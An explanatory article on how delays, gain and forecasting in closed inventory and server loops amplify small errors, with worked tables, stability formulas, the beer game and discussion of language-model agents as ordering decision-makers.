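# How automated agents in closed operational loops turn small misreadings into large errors

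## Closed loops, delays and the bullwhip effect

An automated agent that reorders goods for a shop works in a *closed loop*, meaning that its actions change the readings on which it bases its next actions. For example, the jars it orders today will later appear in its stock count. Agents that set prices and then read sales, or add servers and then read the load on them, also work in closed loops. Most such loops work well enough. But when actions take effect late and the agent doesn't account for those still pending, an error too small to matter by itself can keep the system oscillating for months.

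Suppose a shop always sells exactly 10 jars of coffee a week and wants 30 on the shelf. Every Monday an agent counts the jars and places an order, which arrives three weeks later, just before that Monday's count. It orders 10 jars to replace the week's sales, plus any shortfall from 30 or minus any excess. In week 1, ten jars are hidden behind a box of tea, so the agent counts 20 and orders 20. Every later count is correct. The first pair of columns below shows the results for this agent. The second pair shows the results for an agent that makes the same miscount but also keeps track of the jars on order.

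| Week | Jars on shelf, first agent | Its order | Jars on shelf, second agent | Its order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 (counted as 20) | 20 | 30 (counted as 20) | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 5 | 40 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| 7 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| 8 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 9 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
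| 11 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 12 | 40 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| 13 | 60 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| 14 | 70 | 0 | 30 | 10 |

The ten surplus jars arrive in week 4. The first agent sees 40 on the shelf and sensibly orders nothing. But that cut will not show on the shelf until week 7, so in weeks 5 and 6 the agent sees the same surplus and cuts again. The stock then falls to 10, the agent over-orders for three or four weeks in a row, and by week 14 it has 70 jars. If nobody steps in, the stock cycles between 10 and 70 jars every eleven weeks indefinitely.

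A *stock* is any quantity that accumulates, which in this shop is the jars on the shelf. The *delay* is the time between an action and its visible effect, here three weeks. The *gain* is the share of a perceived gap that the agent tries to close in one step. Both agents here have a gain of 1, while an agent that ordered half of what was missing would have a gain of 0.5. The *supply line* is the goods ordered but not yet delivered, normally 20 jars when the agent does its Monday count. The *inventory position* is the stock on hand, minus unfilled customer orders, plus the supply line, which normally comes to 50 jars.

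Each Monday, the second agent orders enough jars to bring the inventory position up to 60, a rule known as an *order-up-to policy*. In week 2 it finds 30 jars on the shelf and 30 on the way, so it orders nothing, and the disturbance has ended by week 5.

A *misreading* is any error in what the agent believes about its situation, whether about demand, stock or its own past actions. The miscount in week 1 was a misreading of stock and lasted one week. The first agent's more damaging misreading is of its own orders, which it stops counting as soon as it places them.

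John Sterman, a system dynamics researcher at MIT, uses two examples in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987) to show when an agent needs to remember its earlier actions. A person hammering in a nail can look, strike and look again without remembering earlier blows, because each blow shows its effect at once. A diner who followed the same routine in a restaurant would order another meal each time the waiter passed, until the table was piled with dinners, because the diner would stay hungry during the delay between ordering and eating.

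### Swings and runaways

The coffee shop's problem is *oscillation*. Each correction is in the right direction (too many jars, so order fewer) but comes too late and too often. Kleiner's *Jay Forrester's Shock to the System* gives a household example, in which a thermostat whose sensor still reports cold keeps heating a building that is already warm enough, then overcools it for the same reason. The next section calculates how large the gain can be, for a given delay, before such swings stop dying out.

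In a *runaway*, the correction increases the error. Suppose an agent orders sandwiches for a café each day, matching the number sold the day before, and the staff throw away the leftovers. One wet Tuesday, the café sells 30 of its 40 sandwiches. The agent orders 30 for Wednesday, the café sells them all by noon, and the agent takes 30 to be the demand. Every slow day lowers the order, and no busy day can raise it, because the café cannot sell sandwiches it does not have. The agent's action pushes its reading further in the direction of the first error, and a lower gain would only slow the decline.

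The best-known story of a firm misreading a signal it had produced is about Volvo, and Hau Lee, a Stanford professor of engineering and management science, tells it in his talks. CFO's *Chain Reaction* (2002) retells it as follows. In the mid-1990s, Volvo had too many green cars, so its sales and marketing departments began offering special deals on them. Nobody told the manufacturing department, which saw green cars selling, concluded that buyers liked the colour, and raised production.

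This story is thin evidence. CFO presents it as one of Lee's anecdotes, and Watson (2017), in *Four Lessons from Hau Lee's Green Car Story*, retells it from memory of a talk heard in the late 1990s or early 2000s. Neither account gives a number of cars or cites anything from Volvo. The story is better as a parable than as a case study, but the mechanism is sound. Manufacturing had accurate sales figures but misjudged what had caused them. If marketing discounts the new green cars as well, the loop closes and each round of discounts reinforces the error. Watson adds that an algorithm that sets production from sales by colour, without data on discounts or how long each car stood unsold, will repeat the mistake on its own.

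### From General Electric to the bullwhip

The systematic study of such loops in business began with Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who had spent years designing automatic control devices for the US Navy. *History of the Beer Game* (Martinez-Moyano, 2024) quotes his recollection of how it started. In 1956–57, people from General Electric came to him about a household-appliance factory in Kentucky that would work three shifts, seven days a week, one year and lay off half its people two or three years later. Forrester calculated by hand, week by week, how the firm's rules for hiring and production would affect its inventories and backlogs, and found that production would swing even if customer demand stayed constant. The usual explanation for the swings had been the business cycle.

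In 1958, Jay Forrester published a model of a whole supply chain, from retailer through distributor to factory, in *Harvard Business Review*. His book *Industrial Dynamics* followed in 1961. The field that grew out of this work is now called system dynamics.

In Kleiner's account of such a chain, retail sales rose by 10 percent. Retailers ordered more, waited weeks for delivery, and ordered more again in the meantime. Wholesalers and distributors did the same, and orders at the factory jumped by 51 percent. About six months later the goods had all arrived, shops had too much stock, and factory production eventually fell to 3 percent below its starting level. Kleiner presents these figures as General Electric's own data, which may be a mistake. Martinez-Moyano shows that Forrester also used a sudden 10 percent rise in retail sales as the test input for the simulated chain in his 1958 article,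 so it is safer to read the percentages as describing the model than the company.

*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes how Procter & Gamble's logistics executives examined orders for Pampers. Babies use nappies at a steady rate, and retail sales fluctuated only moderately. Distributors' orders varied much more, and Procter & Gamble's own orders for materials from suppliers such as 3M varied more still. The company called this the "bullwhip" effect because a small movement at the handle of a whip grows along its length.

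Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) defined the bullwhip effect precisely in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*. Orders to the supplier tend to have a larger variance than sales to the buyer, and the distortion grows as it travels up the chain. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The *bullwhip ratio* is the variance of a stage's orders divided by the variance of customer demand, and a ratio above 1 means amplification.

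A small calculation shows how easily the bullwhip ratio rises, even when nobody loses track of a delivery or miscounts anything. Suppose customers buy 10, 12, 10 and 8 units in four successive weeks, and the pattern repeats. The mean is 10 and the variance is 2. The shop expects each change to continue, so it orders the week's sales plus the change since the week before. Its orders are 12, 14, 8 and 6 units. The mean is still 10, but the variance is 10, so the bullwhip ratio is 10 ÷ 2 = 5. If the shop's supplier applies the same rule to the shop's orders, it will order 18, 16, 2 and 4 units, with a variance of 50 and a ratio to customer purchases of 50 ÷ 2 = 25.

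Amplification is not inevitable. Lee and colleagues start from a case without it, which rests on four conditions: the buyer does not use past demand for forecasting, the supplier can always deliver after a fixed delay, placing an order has no fixed cost, and the purchase price stays constant. The best policy is then to order up to a constant level, so each order equals the previous period's demand and the ratio is exactly 1. Lee and colleagues derive their four causes of the bullwhip effect by dropping these conditions one at a time.

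The ratio is a less reliable measure when demand is constant or nearly constant. In the coffee shop, demand had zero variance, so the ratio is undefined even though orders swung from 0 to 30. When demand varies only slightly, a modest swing in orders produces an enormous ratio.

### The beer game

Much of the evidence on how people, and lately software, make ordering decisions comes from one exercise, now usually called the *beer game*. It began as a production and distribution model that Forrester's group used in MIT's summer teaching from 1958, and by the early 1960s it had become a table-top simulation with four stages. The goods were at first household appliances or left unspecified. Beer appeared in 1973, and Sterman named the exercise the Beer Distribution Game in 1984.

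Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Orders travel up this chain and beer travels down it. Each week, a player receives any beer that has arrived and fills the incoming order and any backlog as far as stock allows. The player's only decision is how many cases to order from the next stage up. The factory's player instead decides how many to brew, with no limit on capacity or raw materials. Every case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and every case owed to a customer costs $1.00. The team tries to minimize its total cost. Each stage starts with 12 cases, which cost $6 a week to hold.

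Players may not talk to one another. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. The others see the orders of the stage directly below them, a week late, along with their own stock, backlog and past orders. (On the physical board a player can also glance sideways at a neighbour's pile of beer, as Sterman concedes, so the isolation is never quite complete.)

Beer takes two weeks to ship from one stage to the next, and orders also take time to travel up the chain, though descriptions differ on how long. Martinez-Moyano gives two weeks for ordering as well, while Sterman puts the retailer's shortest wait at three weeks in one passage and four in another. The backlog charge has also changed, and was $2.00 in versions from 1969 on. Costs from two studies are comparable only if both used the same settings.

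In the standard game, customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week from week 5 onward. The organisers tell players the game will last 50 weeks but stop it at about week 36, so that nobody runs down their stock as the end approaches. Over those 36 weeks, customer demand has a variance of only about 1.6, so a stage whose orders have a standard deviation of four cases (a variance of 16) has a bullwhip ratio of about 10.

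Some of that amplification is legitimate. With a four-week wait for deliveries, a retailer whose sales rise from four cases a week to eight needs 32 cases on order instead of 16. Besides permanently increasing its weekly order, it therefore has to order 16 extra cases once, and more to replace the stock it lost in the meantime. The wholesaler sees only larger orders and can't tell how much of the increase is a one-off refill and how much will last. If it orders as though the whole increase were permanent, the distributor sees an even larger increase.

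A stage that runs out of beer also makes its customer wait longer. If the customer responds by ordering still more, the supplier falls further behind. The shortage and the extra orders briefly reinforce each other within the larger swing, which ends in a glut when everything arrives. In Martinez-Moyano's summary of the typical game, orders oscillate, and they get larger and peak later at each stage up the chain. Sterman's experiment with the game, discussed later, measured how much of the supply line people ignore.

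### A language model in the player's seat

Formulas made the decisions in Forrester's models, and people made them in the classroom. A language-model agent is a third kind of decision-maker. A program writes out the week's situation as text, a large language model (the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) produces a reply, and the program turns that reply into an order. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) used these agents for all four roles in the beer game.

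Nobody sets the gain of a language-model agent the way a designer sets it in a formula. The agent's gain, meaning how strongly its orders respond to a shortage, depends on the model and the wording of its instructions, and an outsider can only estimate it from the orders. Long and colleagues therefore treat the choice of model, the prompt and the information shared between agents as adjustable settings that affect cost, much as a control engineer would treat the settings of a controller.

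Memory is the next difficulty, because the model retains nothing of the game between calls. It has only the text that the surrounding program supplies, and it can take in only a limited amount. A human player can look at the board and see the beer on its way, but the agent can account for that beer only if the program states what is in the supply line or includes enough past orders and deliveries for the model to work it out. If the program supplies neither, the agent is in the same position as the first coffee-shop agent, however well it reasons.

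A language model also generally picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce an order of 8 on one run and 12 on the next, whereas a formula given the same numbers always returns the same order. This variation would hardly matter in a single exchange, but in a loop the four extra cases change the stock, backlog and shipments described in every later prompt, and two runs that began identically drift apart. Long and colleagues use the term *agent bullwhip* to describe how differences between repeated runs of the same agents facing the same demand grow over time and further up the supply chain.

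The bullwhip ratio compares orders with demand within one run, so it does not measure this variation between runs. Four agents that over-ordered heavily but identically every time would have a very high ratio and no agent bullwhip. A firm could plan around such agents, though this would cost money. It is harder to plan around agents that do well in most runs and very badly in a few, because a trial of one or two runs may miss the bad ones.

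## When one delayed loop settles, swings or runs away

The coffee-shop agent that lost track of its orders had a gain of 1 and waited three weeks for each delivery. The gain and the delay together determine whether a small disturbance to its stock dies out or grows, and the threshold can be derived from one equation.

Let x(t) be the gap in period t, meaning stock on hand minus the target, so that a surplus counts as positive. In each period the agent orders enough to replace what it sold, minus a share *a* of the gap it sees. The replacement cancels the sales, which leaves only the corrections to change the gap. At best, an order arrives in time for the next count. If it takes *d* further periods, the correction that lands now answers a gap from *d* periods ago:

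x(t+1) = x(t) − a·x(t−d)

In the coffee shop *d* is 2, because Monday's order shows up at the third count after it instead of the first.

### How large the gain can be

At the dividing line the gap swings for ever at a constant height. So suppose it follows the wave x(t) = cos(θt), where θ is the angle the wave advances in one period. School trigonometry gives the change from one period to the next as −2·sin(θ/2)·sin(θt + θ/2). By the equation above, that change must also equal −a·cos(θt − θd), which is the same as −a·sin(θt − θd + π/2). Two waves coincide only if they have the same height and the same timing. Equal heights require a = 2·sin(θ/2). Equal timing requires θ/2 = π/2 − θd, so θ = π/(2d+1). Putting this angle into the expression for *a* gives the limit:

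a = 2·sin(π/(4d+2))

A full swing at the limit lasts 2π/θ, which comes to 4d+2 periods.

This finds a gain at which a swing can last for ever. Showing that the loop settles at every smaller positive gain and fails to settle at every larger one takes more work. *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0* (Matsunaga, 1999) builds the solutions from powers of complex numbers. A swing dies out if its number has a size below 1 and grows if the size is above 1. For a tiny positive gain, all the sizes are below 1. None reaches 1 before the gain hits the limit, and any that reaches 1 keeps growing as the gain rises, so raising the gain further cannot make an unstable loop stable again. The limit itself goes back to *A note on difference-delay equations* (Levin and May, 1976), published in a population biology journal. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) proves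 it again in the sine form, for AI agents that check one another's claims late.

A gain below the limit only guarantees that the swings die out eventually. To close the gap without overshooting, the agent needs a much smaller gain, at most dᵈ/(d+1)ᵈ⁺¹ when *d* is 1 or more. *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (Berezansky and Braverman, 2009) cites this condition from earlier literature.

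| Further periods of delay, d | Largest gain without any swing | Gain at which swings stop dying out | Length of a swing at that limit (periods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.618 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.105 | 0.445 | 14 |
| 4 | 0.082 | 0.347 | 18 |

The coffee-shop agent, with a gain of 1 and *d* at 2, was well over its limit of 0.618. For long delays the limit is close to π/(2d+1), so doubling the delay roughly halves it. For an agent that adjusts its orders continuously, the gain per unit of time multiplied by the delay must stay below π/2, or about 1.57 (Warburton, Disney and colleagues, 2004, *Further insights into "The stability of supply chains"*).

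### One duplicated order

Suppose an agent with *d* = 2 wrongly concludes that an order for 10 units failed and sends it again. Ten surplus units arrive in period 0, and from then on the agent reads its stock perfectly. The table shows the surplus for three gains, with shortages as negative numbers. The last column is for an agent that also counts its supply line, though its records omitted the duplicate until it arrived.

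| Period | Gain 0.1 | Gain 0.5 | Gain 0.8 | Gain 0.8, supply line counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | −6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 7 | −5 | −14 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 6.1 | −7.5 | −15.6 | 0 |
| 7 | 5.3 | −7.5 | −10.8 | 0 |
| 8 | 4.6 | −5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 9 | 4.0 | −1.3 | 12.9 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 21.5 | 0 |
| 11 | 3.0 | 5 | 21.2 | 0 |
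| 12 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 10.9 | 0 |
| 13 | 2.3 | 4.4 | −6.3 | 0 |
| 14 | 2.0 | 1.9 | −23.3 | 0 |
| 15 | 1.7 | −0.9 | −32.0 | 0 |

At a gain of 0.5, each peak is about three-quarters the size of the one before: 10 too many, then 7.5 too few, then 5.6 too many. At 0.8, the peaks grow by around half each time, from 10 to 15.6, 21.5 and 32. In both cases the trouble starts in period 4, when the agent's repeat corrections begin to arrive, as they did in the coffee shop.

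The agent with a gain of 0.1 avoids this by making only small corrections. It never overshoots, but 15 periods later it still has part of the surplus. An agent that faces this delay and ignores its supply line either corrects slowly or swings.

### Why counting the supply line removes the delay

The inventory position includes goods on order, so an order changes it at once. Let y(t) be the gap between the inventory position and its own target, which has to include the goods normally in transit. The agent orders the period's sales minus *a* times this gap. The sales again cancel, and what remains is

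y(t+1) = y(t) − a·y(t) = (1 − a)·y(t)

The delay no longer appears in the equation. The gap shrinks as long as 1 − a lies between −1 and 1, so any gain between 0 and 2 is stable, whether deliveries take a day or a year. As y goes to zero, the agent stops making corrections, those in transit arrive, and the stock on the shelf settles too. In the last column of the table, the overshoot is gone, but the surplus remains until period 3 because no change in orders could have reduced it sooner.

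The order-up-to policy of the previous section has a gain of exactly 1, so it removes the whole gap in one step. According to the textbook *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025), this policy minimises the cost of stock and backlogs but stops being the best choice once changing the order rate also costs money. The textbook describes an alternative, the proportional order-up-to policy, which corrects only a share of each gap, with one setting for stock and another for goods on order. A poor combination of these settings can make the loop unstable.

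How much of the supply line does an agent need to count? Say it counts a share *w* of it. Its correction to the order, u(t), then follows

u(t+1) = (1 − aw)·u(t) − a(1 − w)·u(t−d)

This is the original delayed equation when *w* is 0, and the delayed term vanishes when *w* is 1. If *w* is above one half and the gain is between 0 and 2, the sizes of the two multipliers, 1 − aw and a(1 − w), add up to less than 1. Each new correction is therefore smaller than the larger of the two it depends on, and the swings die out however long the delay is. Warburton and colleagues find the same threshold of one half in continuous time.

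When an agent counts less than half of what it has on order, the delay matters again, though a modest share may be enough to make the swings fade if the delay is short. By Itkin's exact boundary for this equation, the coffee-shop agent would have needed to count just over 29 percent of its jars on order for its swings to fade. The necessary share rises towards 50 percent as deliveries take longer.

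This bears directly on the beer game, because the rule Sterman fitted to his players' orders has the same form, with a gain and a weight on the supply line. Later sections report the weights measured in people and in language models.

The formulas are easy to get wrong. Warburton and colleagues wrote their note because a formula Riddalls and Bennett had published two years earlier did not match their simulations. It understated the longest delay the loop could tolerate by an average of 25 percent across the cases they tried, and was right only for an agent that ignored its supply line.

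### When the agent has the delay wrong

An agent that counts the supply line also needs an estimate of how long deliveries take. The coffee-shop agent ordered up to an inventory position of 60 jars, with 30 for the shelf and 30 to cover three weeks of sales. If deliveries slow to four weeks, 40 jars are on order at any time and the shelf settles at 20. The agent doesn't detect the shortfall because its total is still 60.

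Disney and Towill (2005), in *Eliminating Drift in Inventory and Order Based Production Control Systems*, call this lasting error inventory drift. It equals the mistake in the believed delay, multiplied by demand per period and by the share of the supply line that the agent counts. Ignoring the supply line would remove the drift but bring back the swings. Continuously tracking actual delivery times also removes the drift, but Disney and Towill warn that this takes considerable management effort, especially in a factory where products queue for the same machines.

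The damage is worse if the agent assumes that orders arrive on schedule. Suppose it strikes every order off its list after three weeks, but deliveries slip to four. In the fourth week, an order is neither on the shelf nor on the list. With a gain of 1, the one Monday without a delivery is enough to start a cycle in which the agent eventually orders 20, 0 and 10 jars in turn, indefinitely, even though the shop sells exactly 10 a week. With a gain of 0.5, the agent's orders would settle.

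Control engineers call the general arrangement a Smith predictor, a controller that uses a model of the process to account for actions already under way. Its performance depends on how accurate the model is. In the inventory simulations of *Bullwhip effect attenuation in supply chain management via control-theoretic tools* (2019), poor knowledge of the model left a constant error, which a controller without such a model eliminated.

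### Real swings hit a floor or a ceiling

The swings of an unstable linear loop grow without limit, but a shop's cannot, because the agent cannot order a negative number of jars and its supplier can make only a limited number. *Mitigating Transient Bullwhip Effects Under Imperfect Demand Forecasts* (2024) therefore treats its linear model as valid only while stock, supply line and orders all stay above zero.

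The coffee shop's stock follows the linear equation exactly until week 15, when the two diverge. In week 13 the shelf held 60 jars, and the equation gave an order of minus 20. If the shop could have sent 20 jars back, it would have owed its customers 40 jars by week 18, and the next surplus would have been larger still. Instead it ordered nothing, and because orders can't go below zero, the stock keeps cycling between 10 and 70 jars.

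So an operator can use the linear limit to predict whether a small error will grow, and the floor or ceiling determines how large it gets. The size of the first error hardly affects the eventual swing. If the agent had miscounted by only one jar in week 1, the stock would still have ended up cycling between 10 and 70 jars, but it would have first peaked at 70 in week 32 instead of week 14.

Itkin tested how well the linear limit predicts the onset of swings when the correction levels off for large errors. In simulations of a ten-node network with three different delays, the error converged at gains below the predicted limit and kept oscillating at gains above it. Lasting swings first appeared 1.7 percent above the limit, at the first gain tested there, so the result agrees with the prediction as closely as the test allowed. Itkin also shows that a quantity can swing forever without going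 negative if something keeps pushing it, as customers do in a shop. One of his examples repeats the values 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1.

### Runaways need no delay

The stability condition also requires *a* to be positive. If *a* is negative, the agent's response widens the gap. Suppose an agent reserves servers for a website and each hour requests 10 percent more than the number "in use", a figure that wrongly includes idle reserved servers. A hundred servers become 110 after one hour, 121 after two and 985 after 24. Two pricing programs can form the same kind of loop if each sets its price as a multiple of the other's.

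Each trip round the loop multiplies an error by some factor, which for the servers is 1.1. The error grows exponentially if the factor is above 1, fades if it is below 1, and stays the same size if it is exactly 1. The factor for the café in the previous section was 1, because each day's shortfall passed in full into the next day's order.

Delay can make a correcting loop swing, but it slows a runaway. If the servers took two more hours to appear in the figures, growth would slow from 10 percent an hour to about 8.5 percent, but it would not stop. Counting the supply line doesn't help either when the agent's own actions raise the number it is trying to match. The remedy is to break that link, in this case by leaving idle servers out of the count, or to cap what the agent may reserve.

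### Delay and gain in an AI agent

For an AI agent, *d* is measured in decisions, not minutes. Suppose an agent closes half of any server shortage each time it reads the load, and a new server takes five minutes to start. If the agent reads the load every five minutes, each server is running by the next reading, so *d* is 0, the limit is 2, and the shortage halves each time. If it reads the load every minute, a new server appears only at the fifth reading after the request, so *d* is 4 and the limit falls to 0.347. Closing half the shortage at each reading now exceeds that limit and produces growing swings. Polling more often helps the agent notice a surge sooner, but if it keeps no record of the servers it has already requested, it has to correct a smaller share of the shortage at each reading.

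The time a model takes to produce its answer adds to the delay, because the reading it works from gets older in the meantime. Slow tools and cached dashboard figures also add to the delay.

Lost memory instead reduces how much of the supply line the agent counts. If the list of pending orders drops out of the prompt after weeks of smooth running, the loop can start to swing even though the model hasn't changed and the agent still reads the shelf correctly. A program that trims the list to the most recent orders creates the calendar problem, because it removes the late deliveries.

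Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, attribute such faults to the harness, their word for the software that assembles a model's prompts, runs its tools and checks its output. They define *control lag* as the number of steps between the harness detecting an anomaly, such as a failed tool call, and the corrective signal reaching the model. Until the signal arrives, the model keeps acting on corrupted information. They argue that a better model may cause fewer anomalies but cannot shorten the lag.

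The paper proposes measuring control lag but does not measure it. It reports a test of three models under three harnesses on 100 coding tasks, in which changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points and changing the model moved the score by 2.5 to 5. Because the harnesses differed in context handling, retries and checking, the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from a shorter lag. The paper also defines lag as starting when an anomaly is detected. In a stock or server loop, the delay starts with the action, and much of it may pass before there is any anomaly to detect.

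### What control theory proves about agents

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, study a more complicated agent than the one in the equations above. Their agent can retune its own decision rule while it runs, switch between rules, rearrange its tools and workflow, or revise its goal. They assign a delay to each of these activities, to tool calls, and to computing the action, then add up the delays.

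Their main theorem starts from the rate at which a disturbance would shrink if the agent kept its rule fixed and acted without delay. It then subtracts penalties for how fast the agent retunes, how fast goals and designs change, the total delay, and how often switches and rearrangements occur. If the result is positive, disturbances die out exponentially. In one simulation, the starting rate was 0.609. The penalties were 0.120 for retuning, 0.075 for a delay of 0.03 seconds, and 0.197 for switching at most once every 4 seconds or so. That left 0.217, and the system settled. In another simulation, the same three penalties were 2.800, 0.500 and 1.971, and the system diverged.

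The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Eslami and Yu assume that delay uses up at most a fixed amount of the budget per second of latency, but they do not derive that amount from how any agent behaves. A positive remainder proves stability, but a negative one does not prove instability, so they go too far when they call the sign of the remainder a reliable leading indicator of instability. The diverging simulation is weak support for that claim, since retuning alone used more than four times the whole budget. A separate set of runs is more informative about delay. In those runs, a longer delay did require the agent to switch rules less often.

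Eslami and Yu also match the parts of an AI agent to terms from control theory. They treat reasoning as an internal state with a computation delay, memory as an additional state that may drift, and a tool call as a switch that adds its own latency. These analogies make a good checklist of places to look for delay, but no theorem in the work shows that a language model satisfies the smoothness conditions and bounds that the proofs require, and the simulations contain no language model. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that checking the assumptions for such models may be difficult. They also include a term for misunderstood language in the signals the agent receives but set it to zero, so their results leave out one of the most likely sources of a first misreading.

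## How forecasts, batches and long chains multiply a swing

An agent that counts everything it has on order can keep its own stock steady while its orders to its supplier vary more than its sales. Lee and colleagues trace this to four causes: buyers update their forecasts from recent demand, order in batches, order more than they need when goods are scarce, and stock up when goods are cheap. In these models, each buyer tracks its orders and delays correctly and minimises its own expected cost, but the supplier still gets a distorted signal of demand.

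### Forecasts

Suppose a shop sells 100 jars a week on average, and half of any departure from the average carries over into the following week. After selling 108 in one week, the shop should expect to sell 104, 102 and 101 in the next three. If its inventory position has to cover those three weeks, it needs 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 more jars than usual. It therefore orders 115 jars, 108 to replace what it sold plus the extra 7. The supplier sees an order 15 above average, although customers bought only 8 more jars than average.

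Lee and colleagues prove that this is the cheapest policy when each period's demand is a constant, plus a share ρ of the previous period's demand, plus a random shock. Let L be the number of periods of demand that the inventory position has to cover, here 3. Dividing their formula for the variance of orders by the variance of demand gives

bullwhip ratio = 1 + 2ρ(1 − ρᴸ)(1 − ρᴸ⁺¹)/(1 − ρ)

With ρ at 0.5 and L at 3, the ratio is 2.64. Faster delivery lowers it, but even at L = 1 it is 1.75. If busy weeks tend to precede slow ones, the effect reverses. At ρ = −0.5 the best policy spreads each surprise over two orders, and the ratio falls to 0.30. (The proof lets the shop return surplus stock free of charge, which matters little if average demand is large compared with its fluctuations.)

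Few shops know their ρ. Many just average recent sales, and Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, work out what follows if they do. They published the same analysis as a journal article, *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, in 2000. Their retailer forecasts with a moving average of the last p periods and sets its order-up-to level at L times that forecast. Each period it orders what it just sold, plus L times the change in the forecast. The forecast changes because the newest figure enters the average and the oldest drops out, so

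order = (1 + L/p) × newest demand − (L/p) × demand that drops out

If demand in one period is independent of demand in another, the variance of the order is the sum of the two squared multipliers times the variance of demand:

bullwhip ratio ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

The ratio equals this bound if the retailer follows the rule exactly, and is higher if the retailer also holds a safety stock and keeps re-estimating how large it should be.

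The chapter defines L as the lead time in one place and as the lead time plus 1 in another. Lecture slides by Simchi-Levi, one of the co-authors, titled *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, confirm the second definition. An order placed at the end of period t arrives at the start of period t + L, so L is one more than the *d* of the previous section. The coffee shop's *d* is 2, so its L is 3. If it forecast from a five-week average, its ratio would be at least 1 + 1.2 + 0.72 = 2.92.

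The ratio depends only on L divided by p, so a shop whose L doubles needs twice as much sales history to keep its orders as steady. Averaging over 20 weeks instead of five would lower the ratio to 1.35, but the shop would be slow to notice a lasting change. Exponential smoothing, which gives the most recent figures the most weight, produces a ratio of 4.2 when it is set to be as accurate as the five-week average. Chen and colleagues also show that a retailer who looks for a trend amplifies swings more than one who doesn't, even when there is no trend.

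This retailer is less rational than the one in Lee and colleagues' model. Its average demand is constant, and if it knew that, it would leave its target alone and have a ratio of 1. But its reaction is sensible given that it cannot tell random variation from a real change in demand. At ρ = −0.5, the five-week average gives a ratio of 2.98 and the best policy gives 0.30 for the same customers, which shows how much the method contributes.

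### Four stages, with and without shared demand

The table covers a chain of four such stages, each with L = 3 and a five-week average. It gives the variance of the last stage's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. The first column of ratios is the lower bound that Chen and colleagues give for stages that forecast from the orders they receive. The second comes from applying the ordering rule stage by stage, without safety stock. In the last column, every stage forecasts from customer demand.

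| Stages | Forecasts from orders received, lower bound | Forecasts from orders received, rule applied exactly | Forecasts from customer demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 24.9 | 41.0 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 72.7 | 172 | 17.3 |

The bound assumes that variance grows by a factor of 2.92 at each stage. By the fourth stage, the true figure is more than twice the bound because the retailer's orders, unlike its customers' purchases, have a pattern. A busy week raises one order and lowers another five weeks later. The next stage's moving average responds especially strongly to swings that take ten weeks, because the newest figure is at its peak when the figure dropping out is at its trough. Each stage makes such a swing 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 times as tall, which multiplies its variance by 4.84. These swings become more dominant further up the chain.

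Testing only one stage can therefore be misleading. Ouyang and Daganzo (2005), in *Some Properties of Decentralized Supply Chains*, simulate a chain whose customers' demand combines a fast fluctuation with a slow one half its height. The variance of orders falls over the first few suppliers, because their ordering rule damps the fast fluctuation, and then rises, because the same rule amplifies the slow one. Someone who measured only the first supplier would conclude that the rule was safe. Ouyang and Daganzo propose checking the swing that a stage amplifies most. If a stage amplifies no swing of any length, a chain of identical stages won't either.

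Sharing customer demand helps because the stages stop forecasting from one another's reactions, so their adjustments add up instead of multiplying. If the average that everyone uses rises by one jar a week, each stage needs three more jars in its inventory position. The retailer orders 3 extra on top of the sales it is replacing, the wholesaler passes on those 3 and adds 3 of its own, and by the fourth stage the extra order is 12. The chain's final orders vary exactly as much as those of a single shop with an L of 12, with a variance 1 + 24/5 + 288/25 = 17.3 times that of customer demand.

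That also explains why some amplification remains. Knowing what customers bought doesn't shorten the deliveries between stages, and if sales really have risen, those pipelines have to be filled with more goods. In this model, though, sales never rise, so all four stages are refilling in response to the same false alarm. Faster deliveries or a longer average would reduce the amplification further. Cutting L from 3 to 2 at every stage lowers the 17.3 to 9.3, and a ten-week average lowers it to 6.3.

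A manufacturer that manages the retailer's stock itself no longer has to interpret the retailer's orders. But if it updates its forecast from sales and still waits for its own materials, Chen and colleagues' formula suggests that its orders will vary more than sales do, although Chen and colleagues say this arrangement avoids the effect entirely. A later section reports what happened when researchers gave language-model agents shared data.

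### Batches and shared calendars

Batching creates variance even when nobody forecasts anything. Suppose a shop sells exactly 4 jars a day and orders 20 every fifth day, so its supplier receives daily orders of 20, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Customer demand has zero variance. The orders average 4 a day, with one day 16 above the mean and four days 4 below it, so their variance is (256 + 4 × 16)/5 = 64. In general, a buyer who needs m units a day and orders every R days produces a variance of m²(R − 1).

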